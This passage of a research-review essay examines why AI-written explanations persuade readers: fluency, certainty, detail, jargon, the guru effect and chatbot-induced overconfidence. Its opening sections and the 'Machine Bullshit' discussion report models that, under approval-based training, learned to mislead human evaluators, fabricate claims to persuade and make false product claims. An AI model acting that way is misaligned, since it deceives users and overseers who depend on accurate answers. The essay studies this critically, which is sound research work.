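The researchers found the same thing in programming. They trained a model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few easy tests of their own. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it as often as they liked. They accepted wrong programs more often when the programs came from the trained model, by 18 percentage points, although training had barely improved the model at the task. The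 trained model's programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. They were also harder to read, so in this case the errors became more convincing as the text became less fluent.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the story experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. During training, the model was given only the first 500 or so tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that this left out the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible, not answers for being correct.

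Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the whole story available to both models, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Preference training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and its accuracy stayed close to chance. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier research had also lacked access to the full story. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had help the reward model lacked, such as further information about the model's arguments.

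This criticism greatly weakens the original result as evidence about ordinary preference training, but doesn't completely refute it. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training set-ups. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and because they didn't ask people to judge its answers, we don't know whether those mistakes became more convincing. The critics themselves accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people.

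Their fix also suggests that the danger is greatest when raters cannot check the answer, such as a theory about a stranger's marriage. When they can check it, the easiest way for a model to get high ratings may be to answer correctly.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained two small models by rewarding them only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs, whether or not their claims were true. Against a stubborn listener, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. The models also went from about one fabricated claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps, and they fabricated more on subjects outside their training as well. No developer trains a general chatbot on this reward alone, and simulated listeners may be easier to fool than people. But the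 experiment shows that a model can learn to make things up because it helps the model persuade.

### How often current models guess

If fluency is only a weak sign of accuracy, a fluent answer is about as likely to be right as the model's answers in general. That likelihood depends on which questions the model can answer correctly and how it responds to the rest. If two models can answer the same questions correctly, one that responds "I don't know" to the others will give fewer wrong answers than one that answers them anyway.

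*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model would score 100% if every response that wasn't correct was a wrong answer, and zero if every one was a refusal.

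The best models' rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. In late October, the firm measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort, as is Gemini 4 Argon's at high effort. Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are evidently different skills, since the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

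Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and the second 4% of the time, and otherwise they decline to answer. The first gives about 18 wrong answers, so 80% of its answers are right. The second gives about one, so 98% are right. If both write equally well, a reader can judge whether an answer is likely to be right far better from knowing which model wrote it than from the quality of its prose.

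Rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. That 51% isn't directly comparable with the later 59%, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy.

The benchmark's questions are also harder than most of what people ask. Oppenheimer notes that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and get it right. More importantly for explanations, the benchmark covers facts that a model can either recall or not. It provides no comparable figure for how often a model should have answered "I don't know" when asked why someone's team keeps missing deadlines.

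### Is ease of reading the right explanation?

Model-written text is often not easy to read. If people find it convincing anyway, something other than fluency may be responsible.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to take a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a partner. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human partners.

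People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. The average of the two is about 69%, so people did no better with an adviser that was right half the time than they did alone.

By standard readability formulas, Claude's messages were harder to read than the human ones. They averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for people, and used longer sentences and more difficult words. This is not strong evidence against fluency, because the formulas only count things like syllables and words per sentence. Claude's sentences still averaged only 11 words, which is not hard to read. The people were writing short chat messages, and a short, simple message can still fail to make its point clearly.

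Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*. They showed 99 people pairs of articles that fact-checked the same false claim, one written by a professional and one by a language model. The articles in each pair were about equally long, and the readers did not know that AI had written any of them. The models' articles generally scored as harder to read, but about 62% of responses favoured them for clear language, and nearly the same share favoured them for completeness and for persuasiveness.

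Readers said the models' articles got to the point, stayed on topic and had a neutral tone. These qualities can make a text easy to follow, but readability formulas don't measure them. The study may therefore show that the formulas are a poor measure of how easy a text feels to read, rather than that this feeling doesn't matter. But the three nearly identical percentages suggest that some readers formed one overall preference and applied it to every question. They might have called an article clear because they already found it convincing.

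A further analysis by Zhou and colleagues is largely inconclusive. Readers tended to find the models' articles clearer when one readability formula scored them as easier, but the link between that score and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from chance. A second, very similar formula in the same analysis gave the opposite pattern. Because the two formulas overlap so much, it is hard to interpret the result for either one.

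Some research assumes that fluency is the cause. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes a "fluency trap" because 154 participants judged GPT-4's news texts to be more human than those of other models. But the researchers did not measure how fluent the texts were, and a text can seem human without seeming true. Participants also rated texts by GPT-4o, a later model, much less human than GPT-4's.

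### Length, certainty or detail

Stated certainty has the best experimental support of the alternatives, because Steyvers and colleagues varied it separately from length. Liu and colleagues also found signs that it matters. They examined five features of Claude's messages that might explain its advantage: total length, emotional tone, and the frequency of hedges such as "maybe", words of emphasis such as "deeply", and words of extreme certainty such as "completely". When they analysed all five together, only extreme certainty clearly accounted for part of the advantage.

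But this analysis does not rule out length. Its estimated contribution was larger, at 4.8 percentage points compared with 1.4 for words of extreme certainty, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers also didn't control which words Claude used, so something else that accompanied its confident vocabulary might have persuaded people. Sounding sure evidently helps in some settings, but it can't explain every result. In a second study, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used words of extreme certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. And the fact-checks that readers preferred in Zhou and colleagues' study expressed less certainty than the human ones.

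Apparent detail is the other main candidate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounts for much of the AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. When the researchers restricted the AI, participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but did not find it less empathetic or enjoyable to talk to.

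*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides a stronger test, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions that told a model how to argue. They could then check whether instructions that produced more factual claims also changed people's attitudes more. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people who were easier to persuade also drew more claims out of the model. However, an instruction that leads a model to give more facts may also change its tone and organisation, so the number of claims might not be what changed people's attitudes.

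Length and detail are especially hard to separate. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment probably contained more claims than the short ones, so the effect they attributed to length could equally be due to detail. A better test would add words without adding claims, or fit more claims into the same number of words. A proper test of fluency would compare explanations that make the same claims with the same certainty at the same length, but differ in how easy people find them to follow.

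The argument against trusting model-written text can be made without these tests. In the formula, a and b can also stand for the chances that right and wrong answers are long, confident or detailed. Detail may be a reasonable sign of knowledge in a human writer, because inventing plausible specifics takes effort and risks exposure. A model can produce them with almost no effort or risk. Steyvers and colleagues' readers could use all these cues, and their AUC was still only about 0.6.

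People become more sceptical when they notice that a model has given them bad advice. Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. But quiz takers had to be fairly sure of the right answer already to notice the bad advice, and people who ask a chatbot to explain something usually aren't.

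## Why obscure writing can seem profound

Some writers gain admirers with sentences that few of those admirers could explain. This is surprising if people trust text that is easy to process, since they should then distrust text that is hard to follow. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

Sperber's explanation starts with the reader's trust in the writer. A reader can dismiss an incomprehensible passage by a stranger as nonsense, but if she respects the writer, she assumes that the passage means something and blames herself for not understanding it. Sperber thinks the effect can also escalate in a group, presumably because each admirer gives the next one a reason to trust the writer.

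Taking obscurity as a sign of depth can be reasonable if the reader trusts the author. Suppose a reader fails to grasp 80% of deep statements, 10% of ordinary ones and 90% of empty ones. She expects 30% of a trusted author's statements to be deep, 65% to be ordinary and 5% to be empty. By Bayes' rule, when she fails to grasp one, the chance that it is deep rises from 30% to 69%. If she distrusts the author and expects 5% of his statements to be deep, 50% to be ordinary and 45% to be empty, failing to grasp one raises the chance that it is deep from 5% to 8%, and the chance that it is empty from 45% to 82%.

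A user's conclusion that an obscure answer is profound is only as well founded as her trust in the chatbot. Correct answers to dozens of questions about recipes and spreadsheets justify some trust, but she may extend it to a theory of consciousness that neither she nor the chatbot can check.

An essay in Skeptic magazine offers the rival explanation that people value obscure writing because they had to work hard to get any meaning out of it. That might explain devotion to a difficult book, but it explains less well why a single short sentence impresses people.

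### Randomly generated wisdom

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested sentences from two websites that arrange buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". One site uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, who writes about spirituality and alternative medicine.

In the first study, 280 undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students averaged above 3, and only 18% averaged below 2.

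A later study added motivational quotations and mundane statements for comparison. Its 114 participants gave a mixture of random buzzword sentences and vague tweets by Chopra an average profundity rating of 2.72, much closer to the 3.05 for motivational quotations than to the 1.44 for mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

The ratings probably exaggerate how impressed people were. Four of the five options meant a sentence was at least somewhat profound, and the instructions described the task as research on how people experience the profound. Some people also rate any sentence generously. PsyPost's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* describes later research in which people who found the random sentences profound tended to find motivational and mundane ones profound too. But generous rating doesn't explain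 why the same participants rated the mundane statements so much lower.

These experiments don't test Sperber's explanation directly, because nobody told the participants who wrote the sentences. In one study, people who knew who Chopra was rated the random sentences slightly lower than others did (2.3 against 2.6), perhaps because they recognised the style and distrusted it. Two further studies found no reliable difference.

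Obscure wording can also make images seem more profound. Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, report four studies in which 818 people rated abstract images. Computer-generated images seemed more profound with random titles such as *The Deaf Echo* than with no title. Mundane titles such as *Canvas 8* did not have this effect.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

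A chatbot's theory is usually longer than a slogan and gives reasons, so experiments on explanations are more relevant to it. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which explained nothing further.

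The 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts all preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

The effect has held up in later research. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people that found a mild effect among laypeople. Other studies suggest that the extra length of the text does not explain it. In their own online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise.

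In their classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years each rated one version of the explanation above on a scale from −2 to 2. This time, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating for the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the average for the bad one. The explanation covered only one of the 18 findings that Weisberg's team had used, and in the online study, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

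People were also surprisingly tolerant of restatements that explained nothing. In the online study, restatements averaged 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, slightly above neutral, while good explanations averaged 0.89.

Neuroscience may impress people because it is prestigious rather than because it is obscure. (Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little evidence for the popular claim that pictures of brains are especially persuasive.) Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, instead used an equation that nobody could have understood in context. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research from two abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders and one about job seekers with criminal records. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added a sentence with the equation, which came from an unrelated paper on reaction times.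 Its symbols referred to nothing in either abstract.

The equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points out of 100, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Ratings rose by 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and by 13.9 among the 31 people with degrees in other fields, such as education, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology (−1.3). The equation impressed participants who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

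Eriksson suggests that his result is linked to Sperber's guru effect, and it fits well. But an abstract leaves out most of a paper, so readers might reasonably have assumed that the researchers had built a mathematical model and explained it elsewhere. Eriksson also didn't test whether mathematical training itself explained the result.

### When jargon helps and when it hurts

Jargon can also make an explanation less appealing. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when jargon makes explanations more appealing and when it makes them less so. They compared circular explanations, which only restate that the cause produces the effect, with fuller ones. One example was about why some candy gives off light when crushed. The plain circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this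 can result in visible light". The jargon version was "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". The complete explanation described how crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges energy that becomes visible light.

In three of the experiments, with over 700 people in each, jargon changed the average ratings by these amounts:

| Explanation | Satisfaction, when jargon was added | Satisfaction, when jargon replaced plain words | Comprehensibility, when jargon replaced plain words |
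|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | no clear change | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | no clear change | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when it made them harder to understand. They were still less satisfying than complete explanations, which jargon never improved.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation when the wording is plain, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. They found that people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so it can't have come from knowing what the terms meant. The effect shrank when people had to answer a question about the explanation or write one themselves.

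The experiments also show that seeming like an expert isn't enough to make an explanation more satisfying. Jargon made the source seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it increased satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. Readers of a complete explanation can judge the mechanism it describes, and jargon only makes that harder.

The main weakness is that the experiments in the table used only three topics, and some later ones only five. People also rated how satisfying the explanations were, not how likely they were to be true.

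### Easy sentences, elusive ideas

These results are consistent with the research on fluency if we separate two kinds of ease. Surface ease comes from familiar grammar, a clear layout and smooth transitions between sentences. Ease of grasping the content depends on whether the reader can tell what the text claims and what would follow if it were true. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is easy to read because it is four words in an ordinary order, but it has no content to grasp.

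Obscure writing may even seem profound because its grammar is normal. Pennycook and colleagues point out that normal grammar implies that somebody meant to communicate something. Similar words in a scrambled order, such as "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract", are just nonsense. The researchers didn't ask people to rate scrambled sentences, but few readers would probably look for wisdom in them.

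Language models are very good at surface ease, and it doesn't depend on having anything to say. Here is an invented reply to a manager who wants to know why her team keeps missing deadlines:

> Your team's delays are not a failure of effort but a sign of temporal misalignment. When individual rhythms drift apart, shared momentum dissolves, and deadlines come to reflect the tension in the system rather than the work itself. Think of an orchestra in which every musician is excellent but no one hears the same beat. This is why pressure only deepens the pattern: you cannot impose coherence, you can only let it emerge.

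Every sentence is grammatical and leads smoothly to the next. But "temporal misalignment" only means that things happen at the wrong time, which the manager already knew. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people prefer explanations that include such empty labels. The second sentence is circular, because drifting rhythms and dissolving momentum are just other ways to describe a team that doesn't finish on time.

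Law (2011), in *Pseudo-profundity*, describes simple recipes for sounding deep, such as expressing a trite observation through an analogy. The orchestra analogy does this with the observation that people who work together need to coordinate. "This is why" then presents the advice as a conclusion, although nothing before it gives a reason to think that pressure would make the delays worse. "Coherence", a technical term in physics, makes the passage sound slightly scientific, as such words often do in mistaken claims of a breakthrough.

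In plain words, the reply becomes "Your team is late because its members don't finish their work at the right times. Pressure will make this worse." Few managers would find that profound. A theory with content is still informative in plain words: "Your team is late because one person has to approve every change, and she takes three days." The manager can check this, and if it is right, adding a second reviewer should shorten the delays.

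The phrases in real replies are rarely this empty, but it is worth checking whether evidence accompanies the reasoning words. When Zhou and colleagues compared COVID-19 fact-checks written by models and humans, the models' articles used more language associated with reasoning but presented less evidence.

### Does training make models write this way?

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether preference training makes such writing more common. It follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in using "bullshit" to mean statements made with indifference to their truth. One form is empty rhetoric, which is fluent and persuasive text without substance.

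Researchers compared two small models before and after training to please customers in a simulated shop. The training raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric by about 40%. The models also made far more false or unfounded claims that a product had the feature a customer wanted. Their claims came to depend less on the models' probabilities, though those probabilities suggest that the models hadn't become more confused about the products.

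Statements that were true but misleading harmed customers' choices the most, while empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how well those choices turned out. This may not carry over to theories. A customer can ignore an empty compliment to a red car and still buy a good car, but a theory that consists of empty rhetoric has no other content.

The counts also depend on a language model's judgment of what is empty. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, but those raters barely agreed with one another about which phrases were empty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.03 and 0.18.

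Replacing human raters with automated ones may not solve this. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and other models overrated the profundity of sentences like those of Pennycook and colleagues. Those models are old, and current ones may do better. Cruz and Lombrozo also worry that models could learn to use jargon because readers reward it, but they did not test any models.

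### Would a plainer theory be less convincing?

Fluency predicts that rewriting a weak theory in plain words will make it more convincing, because it becomes easier to read. The guru effect, in which readers mistake obscurity for depth, predicts the opposite, because readers can now see how little the theory contains.

Cruz and Lombrozo's results come closest to settling whether obscure wording makes an explanation more or less satisfying. Jargon made circular explanations, which had the least content, more satisfying, as the guru effect predicts. It made fuller explanations less satisfying, as fluency predicts. However, people wrote all of these explanations for the experiments, and nobody appears to have run the same test on theories written by language models.

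In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's. The model's advice was shorter (124 words on average against 170) but scored as much harder to read (72 against 57) on a standard formula based on sentence length and long words. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. But the advice also differed in other ways, and they didn't test a plainer version of it, so people may simply have preferred what the model recommended.

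In *LLM or Human?* (2026), some readers of research summaries found technical wording a barrier, while others treated it as a clue to whether a person or a model had written the text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. Neither finding shows whether the wording affected how convincing readers found the research or how highly they thought of it. The simplifications also sometimes distorted the science, so in a comparison of plain and obscure wording, readers might be responding to a different claim.

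A proper test would therefore need experts to confirm that the plain and obscure versions of each theory make the same claims. It should also vary whether readers think the theory comes from a source they trust. If Sperber is right, obscurity should help a weak theory mainly when readers trust its source. If readers just assume that unfamiliar terms fill the theory's gaps, obscurity should help even when they know nothing about the source.

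## The illusion of explanatory depth and chatbot answers

People can overestimate how much they have learned from even a plain, accurate explanation. Someone who reads how a zipper works may follow every sentence, then find ten minutes later that she can't explain it to a child. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they exposed it:

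1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as can openers and zippers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, with a causal chain connecting the steps.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
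5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Researchers measure the illusion by how far people's ratings of their own understanding drop after they try to explain something. Someone who rates her understanding of zippers at 5 before trying to explain them and at 3 afterwards shows a drop of 2 points. Many later experiments keep only the core of the procedure, in which people rate their understanding, write an explanation and rate their understanding again. The drop appears in children and adults, and in experts and novices.

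A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding doesn't prove that the later rating is accurate. Someone who struggles to put a mechanism into words might underestimate how well they understand it. To find out which rating is more accurate, researchers also have to test understanding directly or have someone else grade the explanations.

### Why mechanisms mislead more than facts

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) note in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that this overestimation is absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories.

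One reason is that facts are easy to check from memory. A person asked whether she knows the capital of Chile tries to recall the name and either succeeds or fails. If she is asked whether she knows how a zipper works, she pictures the slider and the teeth, and the picture feels complete. She won't notice that she doesn't know what makes the teeth lock unless she goes through each step of the mechanism. People rarely do this, because daily life seldom requires them to explain a zipper. It's also hard to tell when an explanation is finished, since every step can be explained further.

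People also confuse what a thing does with how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. If she interprets a researcher's question the same way, she may rate her understanding highly because she knows how to use the speaker. As the title says, people rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism.

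A chatbot's explanation could strengthen this confusion. It names the parts and puts the steps in order, and a reader who remembers the names may feel that she remembers how the parts work together.

### Explaining a zipper lowers confidence about snow

In three experiments published in 2023, explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. People who had tried to explain how a zipper works, for example, then reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual account of the drop in ratings is that writing an explanation reveals the gaps in it, but this doesn't explain why ratings also fall for things people haven't tried to explain.

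Writing an explanation of zippers does not reveal gaps in a person's knowledge of snow, but it may still make her doubt that knowledge. She may reasonably infer that if she was wrong about something so ordinary, she is probably wrong about other things too. Or she may have realised only while writing how much a full explanation requires, and now judge all her knowledge by that higher standard.

The second possibility is a problem for the whole method. Suppose a participant's first rating of 5 meant "I know what it does and roughly how", and her later rating of 3 meant "I can't describe every step". Both ratings could be accurate answers to different questions, so the drop would not show that she had overestimated her understanding. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had already argued that people misread the first question.

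Misreading probably isn't the full explanation. Rozenblit and Keil taught participants what each part of the scale meant before asking for ratings. Other research suggests that ratings fall only when people produce an explanation, not when they think about the subject more generally. Still, the size of the drop in a single group is hard to interpret. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative, because people in every group get the same question and are about equally likely to misread it.

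### What searching the internet does to confidence

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on whether searching online makes people think they know more. In the basic version, some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others could not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

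They had not looked up anything about those subjects, and the groups were randomly assigned, so the search had raised their confidence without raising the relevant knowledge. The effect persisted when the question specified that they would have no outside help, and even when the search engine returned nothing useful. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

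This measurement compares two groups' ratings before anyone has tried to explain the topics, whereas Rozenblit and Keil studied the drop in people's ratings after they tried. It can show that searching inflates confidence, but not how well either group would have explained the topics.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changed how people judged their own knowledge, but they replicated a related finding that people who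 have just searched online are more likely to search again.

If the effect is real, ease may be part of the cause. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi argue that people become more confident in their own knowledge when a search engine delivers answers quickly and with little effort. This would be similar to processing fluency, but the ease comes from finding the answer rather than reading it. A chatbot makes both easy because it finds the answer and writes it up.

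### The same text, with and without a chatbot

The most direct test with a chatbot comes from Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*. They asked 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, one of which was how zippers work. ChatGPT-4.5 had written a detailed explanation for each question in advance, and the researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups:

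- The chatbot group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations.
- The reading group saw the same explanations on a screen and did not know where they came from.
- The control group received no explanations.

The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how good an explanation they could give. They wrote their explanations and rated what they had written. Ratings fell in general, as the illusion of explanatory depth predicts, and they fell most in the chatbot group. The estimated difference from the reading group was

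β = (drop in the chatbot group) − (drop in the reading group) = 0.54 points

The chatbot group's drop was also 0.90 points larger than the control group's. The chatbot and reading groups had identical texts, so the quality of ChatGPT's writing cannot explain the difference between them.

The estimate is imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 34 students. With a standard error of 0.25, the true difference between the chatbot and reading groups could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero (about 0.05 points) to about one point. An experiment this small also tends to produce a statistically significant result only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so a replication would probably find a smaller one.

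The comparison with the control group has another weakness. Students who had read nothing may have rated themselves low to begin with, and someone who starts at 2 can fall by only one point. But the result doesn't fit the idea that people simply misread the first question. If they had, the control group should have been the most surprised by how much a full explanation requires, because it was the only group that hadn't just read one.

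The reading group's drop was about 0.36 points larger than the control group's (0.90 − 0.54), which could easily be chance in an experiment of this size. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that reading a model's explanation increases the illusion. Something about getting the explanation from a chatbot did increase it.

The chatbot group differed both in having to ask for the explanation and in knowing that ChatGPT had supplied it. Asking might make people feel that they had worked the answer out, much as searching did in Fisher's experiments. Knowing the source might make them trust the text more and read it less carefully, or assume that they could always ask again. An experiment with four groups could separate these causes. Half the participants would ask for the explanation and half would only read it, and half of each would be told that the text came from a chatbot.

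The chatbot also returned prepared texts, which is unusual. In an ordinary conversation, a student who gets stuck can ask what a word means or request another example. The answers could help her understand the mechanism, or could make her more confident without helping her explain it.

### More confidence or less learning?

There are two ways for chatbot users to end up with a larger drop. They might start out more confident than readers, or start out equally confident and then write worse explanations. These invented ratings show how both would produce the difference that Aslanov and Felmer found:

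| Possible pattern | Chatbot group's ratings | Drop | Reading group's ratings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users are more confident at first | 5.54, then 4.00 | 1.54 | 5.00, then 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot users write worse explanations | 5.00, then 3.46 | 1.54 | 5.00, then 4.00 | 1.00 |

The chatbot has inflated confidence only in the top row. In the bottom row, its users expect to do as well as the readers but have learned less, and they don't realise this until they write. They are still overconfident, because their confidence should have been lower. But a warning not to feel too sure would not address the cause, because they would need to read more carefully.

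The students' writing partly supports the bottom row. The chatbot group wrote significantly shorter explanations than the reading group. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the experiment, reports that these explanations were also less accurate, based on coders' evaluations and automatic measures of length, variety of vocabulary and similarity in meaning. The automatic measures alone are weak evidence, since a short explanation in everyday words can be correct, but the coders' judgments are stronger evidence.

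Both patterns may have contributed to the drop, which alone can't show how much each did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people learn less from a text when a chatbot provides it than it is evidence that the chatbot makes them feel they know more.

Research comparing language models with web search also suggests that models weaken learning. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, who learned about a topic either from a model's summary or from ordinary web links. In one task, participants read about planting a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had learned from a model wrote sparser, less original advice, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. Melumad and Yun argue that a summary weakens learning, even when it contains the same core facts, because people don't find and combine the sources themselves.

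The participants noticed some of this themselves. Those who used a model reported learning less deeply than those who used links, even when the model's summary came with links to web pages. They felt they understood less when they had learned less deeply, and one would expect the opposite if chatbots mainly gave people an illusion of knowledge.

These results don't contradict those of Aslanov and Felmer, because the comparisons are different. Visiting several websites takes more work than reading a summary, so people may rightly feel that they learned more from the websites. A chatbot user could also feel that she learned less than a web searcher and still overestimate what she learned. Melumad and Yun did not measure this overestimation directly. Advice to a friend is also not a pure test of understanding, because someone can understand gardening well and write only two sentences about it.

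### Whose ability do users overestimate?

A chatbot user who overestimates her knowledge may have done so before she used the chatbot. To find out whether she has mistaken the model's knowledge for her own, a researcher needs to know how much the chatbot adds to her overestimate. Suppose that without the chatbot she would rate her knowledge at 4 and score 3 on a test, and that after using it she rates her knowledge at 6 and scores 4. Her overestimate is 2 points instead of 1, so the chatbot added 1 point. She has to take the test without the chatbot, or the model's knowledge will count towards her score.

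A third possibility is that she has a fair idea of her own ability but overestimates the chatbot's. If she predicts how well she will do using it, that overestimate will also look like overconfidence.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 participants attempted 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each. They solved 12.98 on average but believed they had solved 16.50. They were only slightly less confident in their wrong answers (77 out of 100) than in their right ones (82).

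Before and after the session, participants also estimated how they would do without ChatGPT, and how ChatGPT would do without them:

| Who solves the 20 problems | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45, from an earlier sample |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Participants' estimates of what they could do alone didn't change. Those estimates should have risen if participants had mistaken ChatGPT's reasoning for their own. They did overestimate ChatGPT's performance, by about 4 points, and thought it would have done better without them.

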